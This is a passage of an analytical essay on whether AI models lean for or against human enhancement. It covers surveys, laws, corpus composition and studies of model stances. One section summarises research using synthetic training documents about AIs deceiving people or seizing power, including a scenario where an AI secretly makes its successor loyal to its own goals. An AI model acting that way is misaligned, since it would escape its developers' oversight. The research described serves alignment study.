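The best evidence on philosophers is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 of them completed, about 23% of those invited. They work around the world but mostly publish in English. Each philosopher could accept an answer, lean towards it or give some other reply. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* includes three questions about enhancement:

| Question | Answers | Other | Number who answered |
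|---|---|---|---|
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2%, impermissible 19.5% | 16.3% | 1,059 |
| Immortality: would you choose it? | Yes 44.9%, no 41.3% | 13.8% | 1,113 |
| Mind uploading: what happens to the person? | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2% | 18.8% | 1,016 |

Among philosophers, 64% think genetic engineering is permissible, more than three times the share who think it is impermissible. But the survey question does not distinguish somatic from germline engineering, or curing a disease from raising intelligence. A philosopher who approved only of curing sickle cell disease could reasonably answer "permissible". In 2018, 72% of Americans accepted editing to treat a serious disease, so the 64% figure does not show that philosophers are more permissive than the public. Asking philosophers about editing to raise intelligence, which 80% of the public objected to, would be more informative.

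Philosophers are nearly evenly divided on immortality. If the 1,113 who answered were a random sample, the margin of error on the 3.6-point lead for "yes" would be about 5.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The question is also more extreme than most proposals to end ageing, since someone might refuse to live for ever but accept 300 years.

The result on uploading is the least favourable to transhumanists. About twice as many philosophers think that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would kill the person as think the person would survive. Philosophers who hold this view about personal identity would not necessarily forbid uploading, but they lack the main reason to want it.

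Philosophers are also much less religious than the American public. About 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 19% accepted or leaned towards theism. Pew found atheists especially accepting of gene editing, so religion rather than philosophical training could explain part of any real difference between philosophers and the public.

### Laws, official reports and moratoriums

Lawmakers are stricter than either group about germline editing. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed policies in 106 countries. They found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. Bioethicists have since argued over whether South Africa's 2024 research guidelines allow it.

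Most of these prohibitions apply whatever the edit is for. Legality usually depends on whether descendants would inherit the change, while the public judges edits mainly by their purpose. In the 2025 experiment by Immordino and colleagues, people were no less willing to use an edit when it was heritable, though they wanted slightly more regulation. The editing that a majority supported in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands is illegal in all three.

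The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants. It therefore rules out germline editing and the genetic enhancement of consenting adults in the roughly 30 countries that have ratified it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company Origin Genomics thinks it may be time to reconsider.

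Several official reports would allow germline editing under conditions:

- *Human Genome Editing* (2017), from the US national academies, said that trials could be acceptable for serious diseases if there were no reasonable alternatives and oversight was strict. It said that trials for enhancement should not go ahead at this time.
- *Genome Editing and Human Reproduction* (2018), from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, said that editing could be ethical if it was consistent with the future person's welfare and did not increase disadvantage or division in society. It did not rule out enhancement in principle.
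- *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), from the US academies and the Royal Society, would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, mainly in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child otherwise. Nobody should start, it said, until editing is reliably precise.

In these reports, the case against gene editing to prevent serious disease depends mostly on concerns about safety and oversight. The Nuffield Council comes closest to Savulescu's view because it judges an edit by its effects rather than by whether it counts as medical.

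Calls for a moratorium are usually contingent too, because moratoriums are temporary. In 2019, after He Jiankui's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries wrote in *Nature* that governments should forbid clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then decide for themselves. In May 2025, two international societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year moratorium. A transhumanist could support either proposal out of concern about deletions and mosaicism.

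### Which humans a model could match

A chatbot could therefore agree with one group while disagreeing with another. If it said a safe edit for intelligence was permissible, it would disagree with four in five Americans in Pew's 2018 survey, and might or might not agree with most philosophers. If it supported editing to prevent cystic fibrosis but opposed editing for intelligence, it would be close to public opinion in several countries but would be endorsing something illegal there. If it said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet, it would match the official reports, and that position is compatible with optimism about enhancement in the long run.

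An average of these groups' views would depend on how many Americans, Europeans, philosophers and doctors it included, so it would not be a neutral standard. A chatbot that always gave a firm answer would also differ from the 39% of Americans who weren't sure about editing babies' genes to protect them from disease. Anyone who finds that a model is more transhumanist than people needs to say which people, and to use the same question wording for both.

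## What does training text say about enhancement?

Four in five Americans objected to editing a baby for intelligence, but training text isn't a representative sample of American opinion because some people write far more than others. The balance of views in the text depends on who writes about enhancement and which of their pages developers keep.

### Why the written record differs from opinion

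People with strong views write the most, and people with no firm opinion have little reason to write anything. Suppose that 80 people in 100 oppose gene editing for intelligence and write one page each, while the other 20 support it and write eight pages each. The supporters then produce 160 of the 240 pages, or two-thirds of the text, although opponents outnumber them four to one.

Developers then typically change the mixture again by removing duplicates from web pages downloaded in bulk, discarding pages that a filter rates as poor, and weighting each source. In the Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, general web pages made up about 18% of the text after weighting, biomedical papers from PubMed Central 14%, one large collection of books 12%, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted 10%. The technology forum Hacker News made up 0.6% and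 philosophy papers 0.4%. One pass through the Pile included Wikipedia three times and the general web pages once.

Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023, is about 80% web pages, 3% Reddit posts and 2% academic papers, and most of the rest is computer code. A bioethics paper therefore counted for much more in the Pile than in Dolma. News stories, sermons and campaign material mostly enter both corpora as web pages. The companies behind the leading commercial chatbots publish much less about the makeup of their training data.

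These proportions show what kinds of text a corpus contains, but not how much of that text is transhumanist or bioconservative. The evidence on that is indirect and comes from researchers who sampled the same kinds of text and recorded which side each document takes.

### News and social media

The figures in the table below come from four studies. Coders for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Science Media Monitor* read the headlines of English-language stories that mentioned both CRISPR and ethics. *Polygenic risk scoring of human embryos* (Pagnaer, Siermann and colleagues, 2021) draws on articles in four languages about the first company to sell polygenic scores for embryos. The main issue in these articles was screening for intelligence.

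The other two studies cover social media. *Assessing Public Opinion on CRISPR-Cas9* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier on a sample of tweets that people had labelled, because there were too many tweets about CRISPR to read by hand. *The Public Perception of the #GeneEditedBabies Event Across Multiple Social Media Platforms* (Ni, Wan and colleagues, 2022) had bilingual students judge posts about the babies whose genes He Jiankui edited. The second study's percentages leave out posts with no clear stance, which made up 43% to 59% of the sample, depending on the platform.

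| Text | Favourable | Unfavourable | Balanced or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 857 headlines on CRISPR and ethics, 2012–2017 | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| 59 articles on polygenic embryo screening, 2017–2019 | 9% | 37% | 54% |
| 1.3 million tweets on CRISPR, 2013–2019 | 52% | 7% | 40% |
| Tweets on the edited babies, 2018–2019 | 5% | 86% | 10% |
| Weibo posts on the edited babies | 9% | 85% | 6% |
| Reddit posts on the edited babies | 29% | 61% | 10% |
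| YouTube comments on the edited babies | 38% | 53% | 10% |

Twitter users liked CRISPR but condemned the edited babies. These results are compatible because only about 4% of the CRISPR tweets concerned embryos. Müller and colleagues scored tweets from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tweets about embryos averaged 0.14, compared with 0.58 for other tweets about humans and 0.70 for tweets about animals. The favourable headlines are also limited evidence about enhancement, since some were about fighting malaria with engineered mosquitoes or bringing back the woolly mammoth.

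The articles on embryo screening most closely match the parent's question about intelligence, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about four to one. About 85% mentioned a slippery slope towards designer babies, though several writers argued that couples have too few embryos to choose from for this fear to be justified.

The posts about the edited babies are reactions to one reckless experiment, and a transhumanist could easily condemn He for endangering the children. But the differences between platforms matter for training, because Reddit users were much more willing than Twitter users to defend He and also wrote longer posts. In the sample Ni and colleagues collected, the average Reddit comment was 43 words and the average tweet 14, so a Reddit comment has about three times the weight of a tweet in a corpus measured in tokens. Dolma includes Reddit but not Twitter.

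The headline sample ends in 2017 and the other three in 2019, and news coverage may have changed since then. In *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, objects to stories that make heritable editing seem normal. It discusses the attention that New York Magazine and The Guardian gave to Cathy Tie, the founder of Origin Genomics. The group opposes heritable editing, so it would be quick to notice such stories, and it does not count how many there are. *Playing God?* (Stapleton and Torres Yabar, 2023) found American online and television coverage of CRISPR "ambiguous and infrequent".

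Most of this evidence is also about English text. *Comparative analysis of media coverage concerning the social implications* looked at four Japanese daily newspapers between 1991 and 2020. It found that journalists mostly presented the life sciences as useful tools, though they wrote more about the risks of genetic modification than about the risks of the other two fields studied.

### Bioethics papers and official reports

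Bioethicists are more favourable to embryo editing than most of the social media users. Wiley, Cheek and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, reviewed 223 publications and judged that 34% (76) endorsed editing embryos in at least some circumstances, 13% (30) rejected it and 52% did neither. However, a paper that would allow editing only to prevent a fatal childhood disease counts as an endorsement, so these figures are weak evidence of support for enhancement.

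Citations give a better idea of whose arguments about enhancement dominate the journals. In *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika (2025) used software to sort 19,488 texts from seven leading bioethics journals into topics, based on which words tend to occur together. Enhancement grew faster than any other topic, from 0.03% of the text in the late 1970s to 0.97% in the late 2010s. They then examined what 1,360 papers on enhancement and related subjects cited. Only three works were cited by these papers in all seven journals: Savulescu's paper on procreative beneficence, Bostrom's on posthuman dignity, and a philosopher's article about whether being born can harm someone. None of the three was by Kass, Sandel or Habermas.

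Many of those citations come from critics, who usually restate Savulescu's case before attacking it, so their papers also add copies of it to the training text. Critics of bioconservatives repeat their opponents' arguments too. For example, *Should we treat aging as a disease?* (2015) quotes Kass's plea to "resist the siren song of the conquest of aging and death".

Bioethicists also tend to write about imaginary technology. Żuradzki and colleagues conclude that much of the discussion has "science-fictional habits of mind", since the enhancement papers cited Savulescu's paper 80 times and the most-cited article from a science or medical journal only 22 times. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar problem in 85 articles on using drugs, brain stimulation or genetics to make people behave better. Many of the writers overestimated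 what was feasible, and few discussed side effects. The review also found that writers used nearly every argument both for and against moral bioenhancement. Some thought that humans are evil by nature and so need biological treatment, while another thought that we should expect less from such treatment because evil persists.

Official bodies are more cautious. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) classified 61 statements on heritable editing from 2015 to 2018. About 54% called it impermissible for now, another 11% said the same but were open to allowing it under certain conditions, 5% were open to exploring it, and 30% took no clear position. Of the 61 statements, 57 raised safety. Only 15 expressly said that enhancement should be impermissible for now, and none said the opposite. The rest ignored enhancement or were ambiguous about it.

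Both transhumanists and bioconservatives can say "not yet", just as both can call for a moratorium. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of the 2018 summit on genome editing, who thought clinical trials too risky but said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

Official reports can also take a stance that some of their own authors reject. In *Reason as Our Guide* (2004), two scientists on Bush's bioethics council complained that the council's report *Beyond Therapy* treated immortality as the goal of research on ageing and gave readers the impression that choosing embryos for intelligence might be imminent. The council had declined to make the changes they asked for.

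### Religious writing, forums and fiction

Religious writers often accept gene editing as medicine. *Ethical Perspectives of Therapeutic Human Genome Editing From Multiple and Diverse Viewpoints* (Joseph, Karas and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 articles and found therapeutic editing generally acceptable from philosophical and theological standpoints. But the Muslim Council of Britain, whose statement is in Brokowski's collection, wanted a moratorium on germline editing and no enhancement. It was one of only four bodies that did not raise safety. The Catholic instruction *Dignitas Personae* also separates treatment from enhancement. Most religious text, however, is in sermons, magazines and church websites, and a review of journal articles can't show what the people who write them think.

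Supporters of enhancement have written a great deal on technology forums, such as the Extropy Institute's early mailing list and, later, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the future of AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Such forums make up a tiny part of any training corpus, but probably a much larger part of its text on subjects that few other people discuss, such as mind uploading.

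Novelists and film-makers have mostly warned about enhancement. *Brave New World* and the film *Gattaca* (1997) are the usual references for designed children. In *Gattaca*, a man conceived without genetic selection has to borrow someone else's identity to become an astronaut. "Gattaca" was one of the leading words in the most popular topic among the YouTube comments that Ni and colleagues analysed. In *Gulliver's Travels*, the Struldbruggs live for ever but keep growing older and more miserable. Favourable examples include Bostrom's dragon fable and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, whose characters live for centuries and alter their bodies at will.

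Even a writer who approves of enhancement needs something to go wrong in the plot, so a dystopia is weak evidence of its author's opinion. It can still teach a model to associate embryo selection with tyranny. Old warnings are also easier to use legally than newer novels, which are possibly more favorable to enhancement, because the copyright on the old books has expired. *Gulliver's Travels* and *Frankenstein* are in Project Gutenberg, a free library that the Pile and Dolma include.

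### The TESCREAL claim

Some critics think that the AI industry itself is transhumanist. In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a family of seven movements that they believe is driving the race to build AI with general, human-level abilities:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, the movement that More founded
- singularitarianism, which looks forward to AI surpassing human intelligence
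- cosmism, which hopes that people will merge with technology and settle space
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future

Torres, a former transhumanist, considers transhumanism the core of the bundle. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* gives some of the evidence. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI, and has put tens of millions of dollars into longevity research. Many of Anthropic's founding researchers and some of its early funders had ties to effective altruism.

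Critics mainly object that the label lumps together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres often writes as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it leads to deaths. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replies that the disagreements are among people who share most of their other beliefs.

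Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community and so has a stake in the argument, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections. So the label may usefully describe what the two sides take for granted, but it is a poor guide to what any particular engineer thinks. A founder's friendships and a funder's donations don't show whether the company's staff would approve of editing an embryo for intelligence.

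Developers' views on transhumanism are also separate from the views expressed in the training text. A broad crawl of the web would pick up both the Extropians' essays and Kass's, whatever the developers believed. Their views could affect how they filter the text, and especially how they carry out post-training, but showing that they hold transhumanist views doesn't show that they act on them in that work. The TESCREAL argument has itself added criticism of transhumanism to the written record, because Torres and Gebru connect the movement with eugenics and racism, and journalists have covered their claim widely.

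### The likely balance for each kind of enhancement

The best evidence about training text concerns germline editing. The views in training text are probably favourable to gene editing as a technology and open to using it against serious disease one day, but opposed to starting pregnancies with edited embryos now. A model could learn these views without leaning transhumanist or bioconservative, because much of the opposition is about safety.

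The balance of views on cognitive enhancement in training text probably depends on the mix of sources. Journalists were mostly neutral or negative about choosing embryos for intelligence, and official bodies either opposed enhancement or avoided the subject. But in academic journals, Savulescu and Bostrom, who both support enhancement, have set much of the agenda. A corpus with a large share of academic papers, like the Pile, may therefore contain a stronger case for cognitive enhancement than one made mostly of web pages. These studies covered text about genes, so they are a poor guide to what people write about stimulants.

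None of the counts above covers longer lives. Both sides have written well-known essays, such as Ezekiel Emanuel's "Why I Hope to Die at 75" (2014), which *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) answers with recent research on the biology of ageing. Medical writers nearly always treat a later death as a benefit, so the written record as a whole probably favours a few more healthy years. Transhumanists have written essays in favour of lifespans of centuries, while Kass's writing and the story of the Struldbruggs count against them, and it would be a guess to say which side has more text.

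The balance is least certain for brain-computer interfaces. Much of the text about them describes patients who regain speech or movement, and is presumably very favourable. Counting it as support for merging healthy people with machines would be the same mistake as counting a tweet about curing mice as support for designer babies.

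## How does divided text become a model's leaning?

A base model can continue an essay in Kass's voice or in Savulescu's. It learns which clues distinguish the two writers, because a moderate blend of their views would predict both men's next words badly.

### How a prompt selects a voice

A good predictor treats the prompt as evidence about who is writing. With only two kinds of author, the calculation would be:

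P(answer) = P(supporter) × P(answer if supporter) + P(opponent) × P(answer if opponent)

Here P(supporter) and P(opponent) are the probabilities that each kind of author wrote the prompt. A model that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it used this formula, even though nobody programs it in.

One phrase can be stronger evidence of an author's side than which side wrote most of the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that supporters wrote two-thirds of the pages about editing embryos for intelligence. The phrase "the giftedness of life" appears in 10% of opponents' pages but only 0.5% of supporters' pages, mostly where they quote Sandel. The author of a page is twice as likely to be a supporter until the phrase appears, and then ten times as likely to be an opponent, because a third of 10% is ten times two-thirds of 0.5%.

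The overall balance of the text therefore matters most when the prompt contains few clues about the kind of document it belongs to. Even a bare question contains some. "Would it be wrong to edit my embryo for intelligence?" looks more like the start of an advice column, a forum thread or a clinic's web page than of a philosophy paper. A base model would draw mostly on how such pages continue, so the many journal articles that cite Savulescu may affect its answer less than one would expect from their number.

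In a chatbot conversation, another clue is that the speaker is an AI. A developer can put a line such as "You are an AI assistant" before the conversation, and the model then predicts what that character, which researchers call a persona, would say. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a particular persona. A base model presumably has a similar range of answers about embryo editing, and that range could differ between personas.

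AI assistants wrote hardly any of the training text on enhancement, so the model has to extrapolate how an assistant would discuss it. It probably draws on descriptions of AI in news stories and fiction, chatbot conversations that people have posted online, and the writing of professionals who answer questions politely, such as doctors. It is unclear how much each source matters. Post-training then makes the assistant the default persona, so a parent who asks about enhancement gets the assistant's answer without requesting that persona. The model can still write in other voices. It will usually write a sermon against designer babies if asked, but that is almost no evidence of how the assistant leans.

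### Comparing a model with its training text

To find out whether the balance of the text matters, researchers can measure the stance of a corpus and of the model trained on it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for politics in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose training data is public and does not overlap.

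The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the researchers drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from the largest corpus and about 200,000 from most of the others. They left out collections of code and mathematics, as well as documents that weren't in English. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two settled any disagreements.

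Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents leaned either way. Among those, the left outnumbered the right in every dataset:

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
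| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |

A classifier made of language models could have a political slant. But when Ceron and colleagues instead counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, they again found more left-leaning text in the three corpora they checked. The classifier may have undercounted left-leaning text, since it recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a set of news articles that people had already labelled.

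The researchers then scored each dataset on eight policy issues: the welfare state, environmental protection, migration, economic policy, financial policy, foreign policy, law and order, and how liberal society should be. Another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed a given policy, and the score was

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of supporting documents and *O* is the number of opposing ones. The score is 1 if every document that takes a side is supportive, −1 if every one is opposed, and 0 if they split evenly. Neutral documents don't affect it.

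Human enhancement was not among the eight issues, but the score is easy to apply to it. The example below uses invented figures for 1,000 imaginary documents about germline editing, judged against three statements.

| Statement (all figures invented) | Support | Oppose | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing embryos to prevent serious disease could be acceptable one day | 300 | 100 | 600 | +0.50 |
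| Clinics should be free to start pregnancies with edited embryos now | 50 | 350 | 600 | −0.75 |
| Parents should be free to edit embryos for intelligence | 80 | 120 | 800 | −0.20 |

The same documents score anywhere from −0.75 to +0.50, so a single score for "germline editing" would mean very little. Another problem is that the score counts documents, while pretraining processes tokens. Suppose the 80 supporting documents in the last row are essays of 3,000 tokens each and the 120 opposing ones are news stories of 1,000 tokens. Counting tokens gives (240,000 − 120,000) / 360,000, or +0.33, so the corpus now appears to favour enhancement.

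To score the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One was that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They reworded each statement in several ways, including negating it, combined the versions with 12 instructions, and collected 2,160 answers per statement. A model scored close to 1 on a policy if it consistently agreed with it, and close to 0 if it gave inconsistent answers.

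They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the eight issues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lay on a perfect upward line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset. The OLMo pairings ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, and Falcon2's was 0.88. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, because many of the model's answers were unusable.

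These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight points, so Falcon2's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. A correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores. If a model were 0.3 more favourable than its corpus on every issue, the correlation would still be perfect, so a corpus slightly against enhancement could produce a model slightly in favour of it.

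It is also hard to attribute a model's stances to any particular corpus, because the four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Falcon2's stances would probably match the Pile almost as well as they match its own training text. Ceron and colleagues stress that they found an association, and that changing the data might not shift a model's stances in proportion.

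A leftward lean would not reveal much about a model's views on enhancement, because Hughes found people from the left and the right in both camps. Law and order may be the most relevant of the eight issues. It was the most evenly split issue in most of the datasets, and most of the models had hardly any stance on it. If enhancement works the same way, divided text might produce a model whose answers vary instead of consistently favoring one side. That is a guess from one issue, though, and the text isn't evenly divided on every kind of enhancement.

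### Changing the text on purpose

Tice and colleagues have stronger evidence that text can cause a leaning, because they controlled their models' training text. They studied AI behavior. Stories and research papers often depict AIs that deceive people or seize power, and they suspected that a model trained on such text might act the same way when it plays an AI.

The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned from roughly 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. One learned from unaltered text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from unaltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs misbehaving, and the other's showed AIs that considered misbehaving and chose not to.

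Other language models wrote these documents, about 2,800 of each kind for each of 2,671 test questions, or nearly 15 million in all. They took the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions and generated no documents for them.

Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows the share of questions on which each base model, prompted to act as an AI assistant, chose the bad action.

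| Text the model learned from | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unaltered text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs. This gap was smaller than before post-training.

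Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the model trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the earlier training text contained a lot of it. More text on one side therefore doesn't always move the finished model to that side, and the same might be true of adding bioconservative essays.

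When the researchers added documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1% of base training, the finished model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time. Adding them throughout lowered the rate to 13.2% but took about ten times as much synthetic text. A small batch of essays could therefore affect a model much more than its share of the corpus suggests, if developers happen to use it late in training.

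This is causal evidence because the researchers chose the text themselves and kept the model design and post-training the same. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance. But the drop from 45% to 9% is very large, and a similar drop occurred on questions with no matching documents.

The result may still not carry over to enhancement, because both the documents and the questions were about AIs. A story in which an AI accepts being shut down describes the persona's own behavior, whereas an essay by Kass gives the views of someone else. A closer equivalent would be millions of documents in which AI assistants advise parents about embryos. Each set of synthetic documents was also consistent, while people who write about enhancement contradict one another.

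The models were also small, and the researchers left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. A direct test would be to pretrain two copies of a model, one with extra transhumanist text and the other with extra bioconservative text, and then ask both assistants the parent's question. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip, so this test would be expensive but feasible.

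### What post-training adds

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. Preference optimisation usually follows, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines which stage of training sets a model's stance. The researchers saved copies of several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, at intervals during post-training. They asked each copy the same 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers per question. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

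Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a popular dataset of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and it was already near its peak 9% of the way through. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular dataset of synthetic tasks, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

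The examples had the same slant. Of those that touched on the test topics, about 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The people who built these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration. Similarly, a developer who has never thought about embryos could largely determine what the model tells the parent by choosing example conversations in which the assistant tends to hedge or agree.

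Preference optimisation with two common datasets changed much less. With one, support on abortion rose by 5 to 11 points, depending on the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which seems a little strong, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. But they convincingly explain the generally small effect by pointing out that the better and worse answers in a pair usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers tell the parent that there are good arguments for and against editing, training the model to prefer the clearer one doesn't teach it which arguments are right.

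The researchers tested this by having another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as better, an algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When they marked the opposing answers as better, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because fine-tuning had left opposition with a low probability. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which penalises a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, hardly changed the model in either direction. So raters can change a stance, but only if the answers they compare really disagree and the algorithm allows the model to move.

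Bhatia and colleagues' results may not conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Ceron and colleagues averaged thousands of answers to measure which way a model leaned, even if only slightly, and found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished one. Bhatia and colleagues measured how often a model took a side at all, and deliberately left pretraining out of their study.

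Both results would make sense if pretraining gave a model a weak leaning and fine-tuning determined how often it showed. For example, a base model might slightly favour editing embryos to prevent disease. Fine-tuning on examples like those in WildChat would mostly hide this leaning behind neutral answers, while examples like those in Alpaca would bring it out. Neither team tested this on enhancement. A strong enough set of examples could presumably also reverse the leaning.

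### What developers ask for

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, though a rule has little effect until they train the model to follow it. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its rules, the Model Spec, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side on a contested question when asked but should otherwise be objective. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A chatbot that followed these rules would probably lay out both cases, help the parent think them through, and give an opinion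 only if the parent wanted one. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

Anthropic asks for something similar in its constitution for its Claude models. Lawfare, a website about law and security, reports that the document prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, so that Claude presents balanced perspectives instead of advocating one. Lawfare also notes how much weight the document gives to people's autonomy. That could tilt a model towards Bostrom's case for reproductive freedom, but Habermas also appeals to autonomy, on behalf of the child. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will act in ways that many people "across ethical traditions" would recognise as sensible. A Catholic who accepts *Dignitas Personae* and a philosopher who accepts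 procreative beneficence would have trouble agreeing on a sensible answer about editing an embryo for intelligence, except perhaps a balanced one.

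## What do language models say when asked?

When chatbots can answer freely, they tend to list considerations on several sides of enhancement, much as OpenAI and Anthropic want them to. When forced to choose, models have mostly accepted embryo editing to prevent disease but rejected enhancement and immortality. But few researchers have tested this carefully. Much of the evidence comes from a website where the public writes the questions, and none of it covers brain implants, stimulants or choosing among embryos.

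### Early tests of chatbots

D'Souza, Mathew and Surapaneni (2024), in *Attitudes of Algorithms*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 a dozen questions about attitudes to gene editing, each to be answered on a five-point scale. ChatGPT described what various groups think and offered no opinion of its own. In four case studies, it handled the medical considerations well but left out some of the ethical ones. Omissions can make an answer one-sided even when it states no opinion. For example, a chatbot could steer a parent towards embryo editing by listing only the risks that better technology might remove.

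In another early test, researchers gave 12 prompts about gene editing to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, varying whether the asker was a Democrat, a Republican or a Communist, or came from the United States, China or Europe. They used software to count different kinds of words in the answers, including words associated with particular moral foundations (categories of moral concern used in psychology, such as care, fairness and purity). The language differed between the chatbots and between prompts. But word counts are a poor guide to stance, since Kass and his critics all write about repugnance.

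In an informal test, someone asked ChatGPT and Claude about four imaginary futures, including one in which people could change their bodies and brains however they wanted and another in which everyone had uploaded their minds. ChatGPT said each future looked good at first glance, then listed four complications. It warned that bodily change might have unknown consequences, a contingent objection, and that uploading would lose the human experience, a principled one. Claude's answers were similar but more nuanced. However, ChatGPT gave the same kind of answer about a future in which everyone was always as happy as possible, so it may have been reacting to utopias in general rather than to enhancement.

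Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, avoided the hedging by reading the models' probabilities directly. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys, including one on biomedical issues, and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they looked up the probability that the model gave to each answer letter and ignored everything else it might have written. They then measured how closely those probabilities matched the public's answers. For a question with two possible answers, the measure is

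similarity = 1 − |*m* − *h*|

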